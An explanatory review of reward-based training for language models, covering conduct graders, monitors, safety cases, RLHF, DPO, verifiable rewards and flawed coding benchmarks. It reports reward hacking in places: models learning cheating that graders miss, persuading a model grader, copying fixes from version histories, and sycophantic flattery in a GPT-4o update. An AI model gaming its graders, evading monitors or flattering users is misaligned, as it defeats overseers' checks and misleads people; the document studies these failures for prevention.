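A monitor can alert people to cheating, but training may still reward it. To prevent that, developers can include the model's conduct in the score, as OpenAI does with the graders described earlier. Such a grader could reject the copied software library even though the copy passed every test.

A conduct grader is part of the scoring rule, so the model can learn to exploit it too. Suppose a trick always passes the outcome test, for a reward of 1, but the conduct grader catches it 80% of the time and changes the reward to −1. The average reward is then 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so training discourages the trick. If a less obvious version is caught only 10% of the time, its average reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so training makes it more likely. The penalty can therefore shift the model towards cheating that the grader usually misses. OpenAI lists persuading a language-model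 grader as a known form of reward hacking.

A developer needs some checks that never affect the reward. If a monitor only alerts people, training doesn't directly teach the model to evade it, so the monitor can reveal misconduct that the graders missed. This protection weakens if developers keep changing the training until the alerts stop, because the model may still misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

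### Safety cases for training runs

Someone has to decide whether the evidence from all these checks is good enough for training to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, these would be *safety cases*, which are organised, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. Other industries where failures can be catastrophic already use them.

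The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposal in which people and AI agents would both review the training tasks. Graders would penalise attempts to exploit the testing environment but would not see the model's reasoning. Developers would track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and would store records of agents' actions that nobody can alter.

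The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under OpenAI's guidelines, a colleague who did not help write the safety case would write a dissent looking for flaws in it, and the training team would have to reply. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. If nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time, training would pause automatically. After a serious incident, researchers would repeat parts of the training with selected elements removed to find out what had caused the behaviour. These comparisons could help show whether rewarding the probing had caused it to spread.

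OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. A safety case also depends on its evidence, so if the graders and monitors all miss the same kind of cheating, the safety case will leave it out too. The dissent and vetoes make a known problem harder to ignore, but the people who can dissent or veto work for the company that wants to train the model. The proposal does give internal oversight bodies access to the documents, and auditors enough access to verify them. In November 2026 the company said it had introduced safety cases, though the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use.

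### Imitation needs checking too

The comparison of reading times makes training by reward look worse than it is, because it leaves out the work that automatic scoring saves. At one minute per answer, a person would have needed about 27,000 hours to score the answers in each of Cheng and colleagues' runs. A program with a reference answer for each problem can score them at almost no cost, and nobody has to write out a full solution.

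Being able to read demonstrations in advance also helps only if someone reads them. The 40,000 solutions came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and an automatic filter selected them. A filter that checks only final answers would let through solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and imitation would teach that reasoning directly.

Training on demonstrations can have side effects that no one could detect by reading the demonstrations, even if they are perfect. After training on the solutions, the Gemma model got worse in every area tested outside maths. The Qwen model also got worse on many tasks, though it improved on some tests of knowledge and planning and beat the versions trained by reward on one set of difficult science questions. Versions trained by reward lost some abilities too, but the losses were less widespread.

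Cheng and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified mathematical model. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 50% of the time and by exhaustive search 20% of the time, and uses a strategy that fails the other 30%. A reward for correct answers favours both successful strategies. If training also includes a very weak penalty for moving away from the original model, algebra and search keep their original ratio and end at about 71% and 29%. Training on a demonstration that uses algebra pushes the probability of algebra towards 100%, and the model may then lose the search strategy on other tasks that need it.

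In this account, the effect of imitation depends on how well the teacher suits the student. Solutions written by one Qwen model suited another Qwen model better than they suited Gemma, which would explain why Gemma lost more. Someone who read and approved all 40,000 solutions could not have predicted this without testing the trained models.

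## How human feedback made the method work in generative models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) lets people compare tens of thousands of answers instead of reading a million. These comparisons are used to train a reward model, which then scores everything else the policy produces during training. OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, this way.

### From comparisons to a score

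Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the InstructGPT procedure in three steps.

1. Hired labellers write good answers to about 13,000 prompts. GPT-3, a base model, learns to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning.
2. Models write several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and labellers rank between four and nine of them at a time. A reward model learns to predict the rankings.
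3. The policy answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step needs no human labels.

The second step has to turn choices into numbers. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that relates the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, to the chance that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

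Equal scores predict that people will choose each answer half the time. A gap of 1 predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, a gap of 2, 88%, and a gap of 3, 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

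Training adjusts the reward model to give the labellers' actual choices the highest possible probability. For each pair of answers, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the labeller's choice. If the model predicted 73% for A and the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.31, and training slightly widens the gap between the two scores. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores the other way almost three times as hard. Only gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the loss. Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores so that the labellers' own example answers average zero.

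People could score each answer out of ten instead, but Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Ranking several answers also saves time, because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons and up to 18.5 bits of information, compared with one bit for a single comparison. But the 36 comparisons overlap heavily. When OpenAI shuffled them into the training data as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so the team had it process all the comparisons for a prompt together.

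### The KL penalty and the policy it leads to

A reward model is most reliable on text that resembles its training data. A policy that simply maximised the score could drift towards strange text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training aims to

maximise E [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

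Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. If an answer is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and β is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × ln 10, or about 1.15 points. The logarithm of this probability ratio, averaged over the policy's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the KL penalty its name.

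The best policy under this objective has a simple form. The score minus the charge must be the same for every answer, because otherwise the policy could gain by moving some probability from one answer to another. Solving for π gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that one answer scores a point more than all the others. Its weight is then multiplied by e², or about 7.4. If it had a reference probability of 0.1, its weight becomes 0.74 against 0.9 for everything else, so its final probability is 0.74 / 1.64, or 0.45.

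| Reference probability of the better answer | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | over 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.96 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000007 | 0.02 |

With β at 0.5, an answer that starts with a probability of one in a million would need a reward 6.9 points higher than the alternatives to reach a probability of one half. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer an answer with that lead 999 times in 1,000. The penalty therefore confines the policy mostly to answers that the reference model already gave fairly often. A smaller β loosens this limit, but training can still reinforce only answers that the policy has written.

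*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that training with this penalty resembles Bayesian inference, the rule for updating beliefs using evidence. In the example, the reference model's odds of 1 to 9 are the prior, and the extra point of reward multiplies them by 7.4.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the penalty discourages the policy from producing only one kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. The penalty can't correct a bad reward, however. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a coding mistake that reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the mistake still kept the output close to natural language, so the model learned to write fluent text of the kind people rated lowest.

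### From simulated robots to chat assistants

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games, starting from random behaviour. A person watched pairs of clips, each clip one or two seconds long, and took a few seconds to choose the better one. They trained a reward model on these choices while training the policy on the reward model's scores.

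On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons produced nearly the same performance as training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, learners given 5,500 comparisons improved substantially in most cases, but they couldn't get past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, human feedback worked better than the game's own score with the same kind of algorithm. A learner exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, but people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task without a ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

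*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added an initial step of imitating human demonstrations, which InstructGPT later used too. The learner then improved on the demonstrations using a reward model trained on preferences.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They started from language models fine-tuned on human-written summaries and collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, labellers still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries about 65% of the time. The study doesn't show that comparisons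 are a better use of money than demonstrations, because labelling took thousands of hours and the team couldn't afford an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations to test against.

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might ask. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Part of this advantage came from the demonstrations in the first step, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT's answers in 73% of comparisons with a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations, a gap of about one point on the Bradley–Terry scale. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used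 to pretrain GPT-3.

The training also lowered performance on several standard language tests. Mixing in some ordinary next-token prediction recovered much of the lost performance, and worked better than a larger KL penalty.

Black, Janner and colleagues then applied the method to image generators in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over a few dozen small steps. They treated each step as an action and scored only the finished picture. One reward came from a network trained on human ratings of how attractive images look, and reinforcement learning raised its scores. Another came from a model that compared the picture with the prompt. When the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the generator sometimes learned to write something resembling the number into the picture, and the scoring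 model rewarded this.

### Why the method suited generative models

A comparison, like a pass/fail score, gives at most one bit of information. A fine-tuned language model already writes passable answers, so a labeller is usually choosing between two reasonable attempts, and the choice is informative. A labeller comparing two strings of random characters from an untrained network would have almost no basis for choosing.

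The reward model then uses each judgement many times. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the learners' interactions, and Christiano and colleagues estimate that the reward model cut the feedback needed by a factor of about 1,000. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with identical rewards, but this rarely happens with a reward model because its scores are graded. However, the reward model adds no information about what people want beyond the labellers' choices. It extends those choices to similar answers, and its scores for unfamiliar ones may be wrong.

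Exploration was harmless because a bad summary affected only the labeller who read it. Human feedback did not make exploration safe. As Kazantzidis and colleagues point out, a robot that learns its reward from human preferences would still enter unsafe states if it trained in the real world. The robots in the 2017 study were simulated. A language model's exploration can also do harm once its tokens are run as commands on a real computer.

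Credit assignment was easier because the episodes were short. Ouyang and colleagues treat each task as a single exchange, in which the policy receives a prompt, writes one answer and gets a score. The Reddit summaries were under 48 tokens long, so each score covered far fewer actions than it would in a 10,000-token answer. Training also applies the KL penalty to each token, which makes that part of the training signal local.

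Feedback helped most clearly on tasks where no program could supply a usable reward. ROUGE, a standard program for grading summaries, measures how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched labellers' preferences in about 57% of pairs of summaries written by models that had learned by imitation. In pairs from a model trained with feedback, it matched them only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward model still matched them 62% of the time.

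The learners in the 2017 experiments had no base model, so the results help separate the contribution of feedback from that of the base model. Feedback gave the learners a goal and saved human labour, but they still needed a great deal of practice. One learned to drive alongside other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, but needed 4 million frames of play. Pretraining spares a language model much of this practice. InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although more than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English and very little of it was code. The choice of task, rather than feedback or pretraining, made episodes short and trials harmless.

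### When the score rises and quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before its summaries got worse. They trained policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to judge the summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, they got worse even as the reward model predicted that people would like them better, a form of reward hacking called *over-optimisation*. Eventually, higher predicted scores went with lower human preference.

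Measuring the effect precisely would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. Its scores counted as true quality, and its choices trained smaller reward models, which then trained policies. For reinforcement learning, true quality followed

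R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. The table shows the shape of the curve for invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.4.

| KL divergence from the starting policy | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.8 |
| 150 | 0.0 |
| 200 | −0.8 |

The smaller reward model's score keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to d, so a developer watching only that score would not see that quality had peaked. According to the formula, quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the whole gain is gone when d reaches e times that value, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times what it was at the peak.

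Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the errors are independent of true quality, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. As the score rose, true quality would then keep rising by half as much on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar bias in their reward model. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

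In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve true quality at any given distance, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more comparisons did help. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) present a theory in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the reference model. Moving further from the reference model helps only until K reaches about log M. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the maximum gain by only about 40%.

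Their experiments covered the same range and again used a large reward model in place of people. The predicted curve closely fitted the best achievable quality, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests, so the exact shape is uncertain. They optimised by selecting or reweighting answers that a fixed model had already written, and have not yet tested the law on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

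### Choosing which answers to compare

The theory by Aouad and colleagues assumes that developers choose the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about the quality of the answers. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind instead chose each new batch of pairs using what the system had learned from earlier ones.

The baseline was an offline version of RLHF, which collects all the comparisons on answers from the starting policy, fits a reward model, and then trains the policy. The new method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, so people always judge the current policy's answers. It also adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each making its own prediction. The policy writes 16 answers to every prompt, and people judge the pair on which these predictions differ most.

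One prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The least useful pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", since a person's choice between them would reveal almost nothing. The most useful pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. A third change, adding a small positive constant to every training signal, prevented this.

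With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, fewer than 20,000 comparisons were enough to match the result the offline method achieved with 200,000, a more than tenfold gain. The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain at a million comparisons, but this comes from extending fitted curves well beyond the data, and nobody has measured it.

The simulated labeller was again a reward model, based on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It both supplied the comparisons and scored the final results, so the experiment couldn't show whether the policy had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The measured gain is good evidence that much ordinary feedback compares uninformative pairs. The gain could be smaller with real labellers, who may be less predictable.

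Christiano and colleagues had already found a reason to keep collecting feedback during training. In one Pong run where they gathered it all at the start, the reward model learned only part of the game from the early clips. As a result, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

### Flattery and judges who disagree

More comparisons can make a reward model better at predicting people's choices, but people sometimes choose badly. InstructGPT gave long, hedged answers to simple questions. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

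Flattery has a similar origin. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people and reward models sometimes preferred well-written answers that agreed with a user's mistaken view over correct ones. A reward model that accurately predicts such choices will reward agreement and so train the policy to agree with users.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model excessively agreeable, so that it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said that several changes had probably combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company said had weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in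 a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

The curve by Gao and colleagues does not cover this kind of failure, because it measures the gap between a reward model and its judge on the assumption that the judge is always right.

Judges also contradict one another. The InstructGPT labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If every pair has a truly better answer and each labeller independently picks it with the same probability, that probability would have to be about 84% to produce this rate of agreement. Each comparison would then give at most 0.36 bits of information about which answer is better, instead of one. Most pairs had only one labeller, so the data couldn't show which choices labellers would disagree on.

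Some disagreements reflect different values rather than mistakes. If 73% of people firmly prefer a blunt answer and 27% firmly prefer a gentle one, the reward model learns a one-point gap, the same gap it would learn if everyone slightly preferred bluntness. Training then moves the policy towards bluntness for everybody. In other cases, a single score can't represent the preferences. If one third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score.

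The choice of judges affects what the model learns. OpenAI's labellers were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests that the main improvements weren't limited to the original group. Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that either group represents the public.

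### Learning from preferences without trial and error

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed that developers can train on comparisons without a separate reward model or any exploration. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

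The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. With the remaining terms substituted in, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as a function of the policy alone. Training then adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices more probable, much as supervised fine-tuning makes example answers more probable.

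For example, if β = 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the implied gap in reward is 0.5 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or 0.69, which predicts that people prefer A 67% of the time. If they prefer A more often than that, training pushes the two probabilities further apart.

DPO avoids two difficulties of reinforcement learning, because the policy doesn't have to try out answers during training and developers can read all the data beforehand. But the objective depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers have changed relative to each other. If A falls to half its original probability and B to an eighth, the implied gap is again 0.69. The loss is the same as before, even though the preferred answer has become less likely and probability has moved from both answers to others that nobody compared.

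Over-optimisation also persists in DPO and related methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found by Gao and colleagues fits these methods too, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

The success of DPO raised the question of whether reinforcement learning adds anything to learning from preferences. A reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond the comparisons that trained it, and DPO can use those comparisons directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that the two approaches produce equally good policies under idealised conditions. In practice, methods that train on fresh answers from the current policy usually do better.

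They suggest the difference arises because a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. If so, a limited set of comparisons may be enough to train a model to judge summaries accurately, but not to train one directly to write them well. Reinforcement learning can then use the judging model to search for a model that writes well. In their experiments, the advantage of fresh answers largely disappeared when the summaries were only two words long, which made writing hardly more difficult than judging.

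The DeepMind experiments fit this explanation. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline RLHF, which suggests that comparing fresh answers helps by itself. It did clearly worse than their online method with a reward model, although a better method without one might narrow the gap.

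## Rewards checked by a program instead of a person

RLHF needs people because no program can reliably tell a helpful chat answer from an unhelpful one. For maths problems and coding tasks, a program can check the answer or run the code and compute a reward from the result. Developers who train on these *verifiable rewards* need neither labellers nor a reward model. Models trained this way are the main evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning works best in generative models when people guide it.

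### How the program computes a score

For maths, developers collect problems with known final answers and prompt the model to put its own answer in a fixed place, such as a box at the end. A program compares that answer with the known one, treating equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 as the same. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of the model's reasoning.

To check code, the grading program compiles the model's answer, runs it on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The answer typically earns a reward of 1 only if every test passes.

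These checks take little compute and apply the same rule to every answer, however strange. If the program is accurate, developers can therefore train for longer than with a reward model and let the policy move further from its starting point.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its successor

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek tested how well a model could learn from such rewards alone. It started with a base model of 671 billion parameters, skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied GRPO for 10,400 updates. Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags.

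The accuracy of the resulting model, R1-Zero, on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem gave 86.7%. Both results were well above the average human competitor's score. The model's answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches. DeepSeek suspects that demonstrations would have held the model back, because human solutions often leave out checking and reflection.

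R1-Zero learned from people indirectly, because its base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Before reinforcement learning, the base model could solve about one AIME problem in six, so the reward had successes to reinforce.

The model also had obvious faults. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and general questions. To produce R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages:

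1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text.
3. More supervised fine-tuning, on a selection of the model's own best answers mixed with examples of other tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts this set at about 800,000 samples.
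4. More reinforcement learning, with verifiable rewards for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Model | AIME | Following instructions (IFEval) | Chat quality (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

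After training on the readable examples in stage 1, the model scored far higher than R1-Zero at following instructions but 19 points lower at mathematics. Closing that gap took two more stages. The last stage hardly changed the mathematics score but raised the chat quality score by 25 points. R1-Zero remained better on some tests, including a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where it scored 88.1 to R1's 78.8.

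These results show that preferences were still useful, but they did not come directly from people. For the helpfulness reward, DeepSeek had its own chat model, DeepSeek-V3, compare 66,000 pairs of answers four times each, with the order shuffled. The company used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### From mathematics to images

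*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) reports that leading models trained with verifiable rewards have reached gold-medal level in international competitions and begun to work on open research problems. Training with verifiable rewards also works on some tasks outside text. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) compared three ways of training the same model on the same visual reasoning tasks.

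| Training | Overall score | Score on unfamiliar kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.503 | 0.328 |
| Reward from a vision-language model | 0.508 | 0.345 |
| Reward from a program | 0.548 | 0.377 |

Training with the program's reward produced steady improvement, while training with the model's reward soon levelled off. The starting model had already learned from many examples, so further imitation probably had less to add. The comparison is good evidence for using a program where one is available, but it included no human raters, so it can't show whether a program's reward is better than theirs.

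### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether training with verifiable rewards enables a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Many compare *pass@N*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts, before and after training.

Training can raise one-shot accuracy while lowering pass@N. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second, so its average one-shot accuracy rises from 6% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both and the trained model only the first, so pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

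In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. This happened in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Base models could also solve nearly all the competition problems that their trained versions solved.

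Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the successful answers to the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. The base model had given at least one sound argument for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@N than its own base model throughout, so imitating a stronger teacher did extend the range of problems it could solve.

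Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, offers an explanation for many of the one-shot gains. An answer that runs past the token limit scores zero, so a model can improve its score just by finishing in time. Yang compared 20 publicly released models with the models they were trained from, using eight attempts per problem. When the starting model often ran out of tokens, most of the change in score came from whether answers finished in time, but when it had enough tokens, most of the gain came from answering correctly more often. Solving problems that the starting model had failed on all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five (3.5%) still fit that description after further sampling or reading.

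This is strong evidence about models of that kind, but most of them had at most 7 billion parameters. All of them were also trained from models that already reasoned at length, so training had less to add than it would have had with a base model.

### Longer training and rare successes

ProRL, a 2025 project, is the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), ProRL's researchers argued that earlier experiments covered too few kinds of task and stopped before real exploration could begin. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes their method as much longer training with a KL penalty and periodic resets. The researchers reported solutions that sampling from the base model did not produce, with the largest gains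 where the base model had struggled. Yang's test of ProRL v2 is less encouraging, since the model's whole gain in physics at its own training limit came from finishing within that limit.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a fall in pass@N can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so further training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but can still make the model's answers less varied. In their experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

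Early in training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that the base model had solved. The researchers then trained only on problems that the current model had failed in all eight attempts. A wrong answer earned −1, so even eight failures could change the policy by making those answers less likely. On difficult benchmarks, this training raised pass@256 above the base model's.

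An exploration bonus can also prevent the narrowing. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) gave extra reward to answers whose internal representations differed from those of the other answers in the group. On AIME problems, their model solved as many in 80 attempts as an ordinary GRPO model did in 256, and it did not fall behind the base model when both had many attempts. The two experiments suggest that much of the narrowing comes from how developers usually train, and that verifiable rewards don't make it inevitable.

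In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues found both effects in the same trained model. On most mathematics tests, one-shot accuracy rose and pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a planning task the model had not trained on, one-shot accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 rose from 34.0% to 51.0%.

The strategy counts described earlier are also mixed evidence. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from the base model's samples. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, which is faster. Training did change the model's behaviour here, but the base model might also have used binary search in a larger sample.

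Higher pass@N doesn't require new strategies either. A base model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts has a 19% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training makes success ten times as likely on each attempt, that chance rises to 87%, even though the model could already produce the solution. Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this result in their simplified mathematical model.

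The argument that training gives a model new abilities is strongest in practical terms. A solution that appears once in 5,000 attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise it, so a model that finds it regularly can do something it effectively couldn't do before. The argument against is that training has hardly ever produced a solution that researchers could show was out of the base model's reach. For ordinary training on mathematics, most of the evidence supports this second view. Support for it is weaker for longer training, methods that reward exploration, and tasks where the base model almost always fails.

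### When the program is wrong

A program can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Suppose that it rejects correct answers with probability f and accepts wrong ones with probability e, at random. With a true pass rate of p, the expected reward is then

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − e − f)p

If f is 0.3 and e is 0.05, raising the pass rate by 10 percentage points raises the expected reward by 0.065 instead of 0.1. The signal is weaker but still favours correct answers. Consistent errors do more damage, because the policy can learn which wrong answers the program accepts.

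Two audits by OpenAI show how common consistent errors can be. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bugs in open-source software. A model tries to fix each bug, and a program tests the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that models often failed. Engineers found flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were so strict about how the fix was written that they rejected correct solutions. OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to be flawed, but even if all the remaining tasks were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

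OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names that the original programmers had chosen, even though the model wasn't given them.

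Programs can also accept solutions that the model did not work out itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied fixes from the projects' version histories. A copied fix passes the tests because it is correct, but passing doesn't show whether the model can write one itself.

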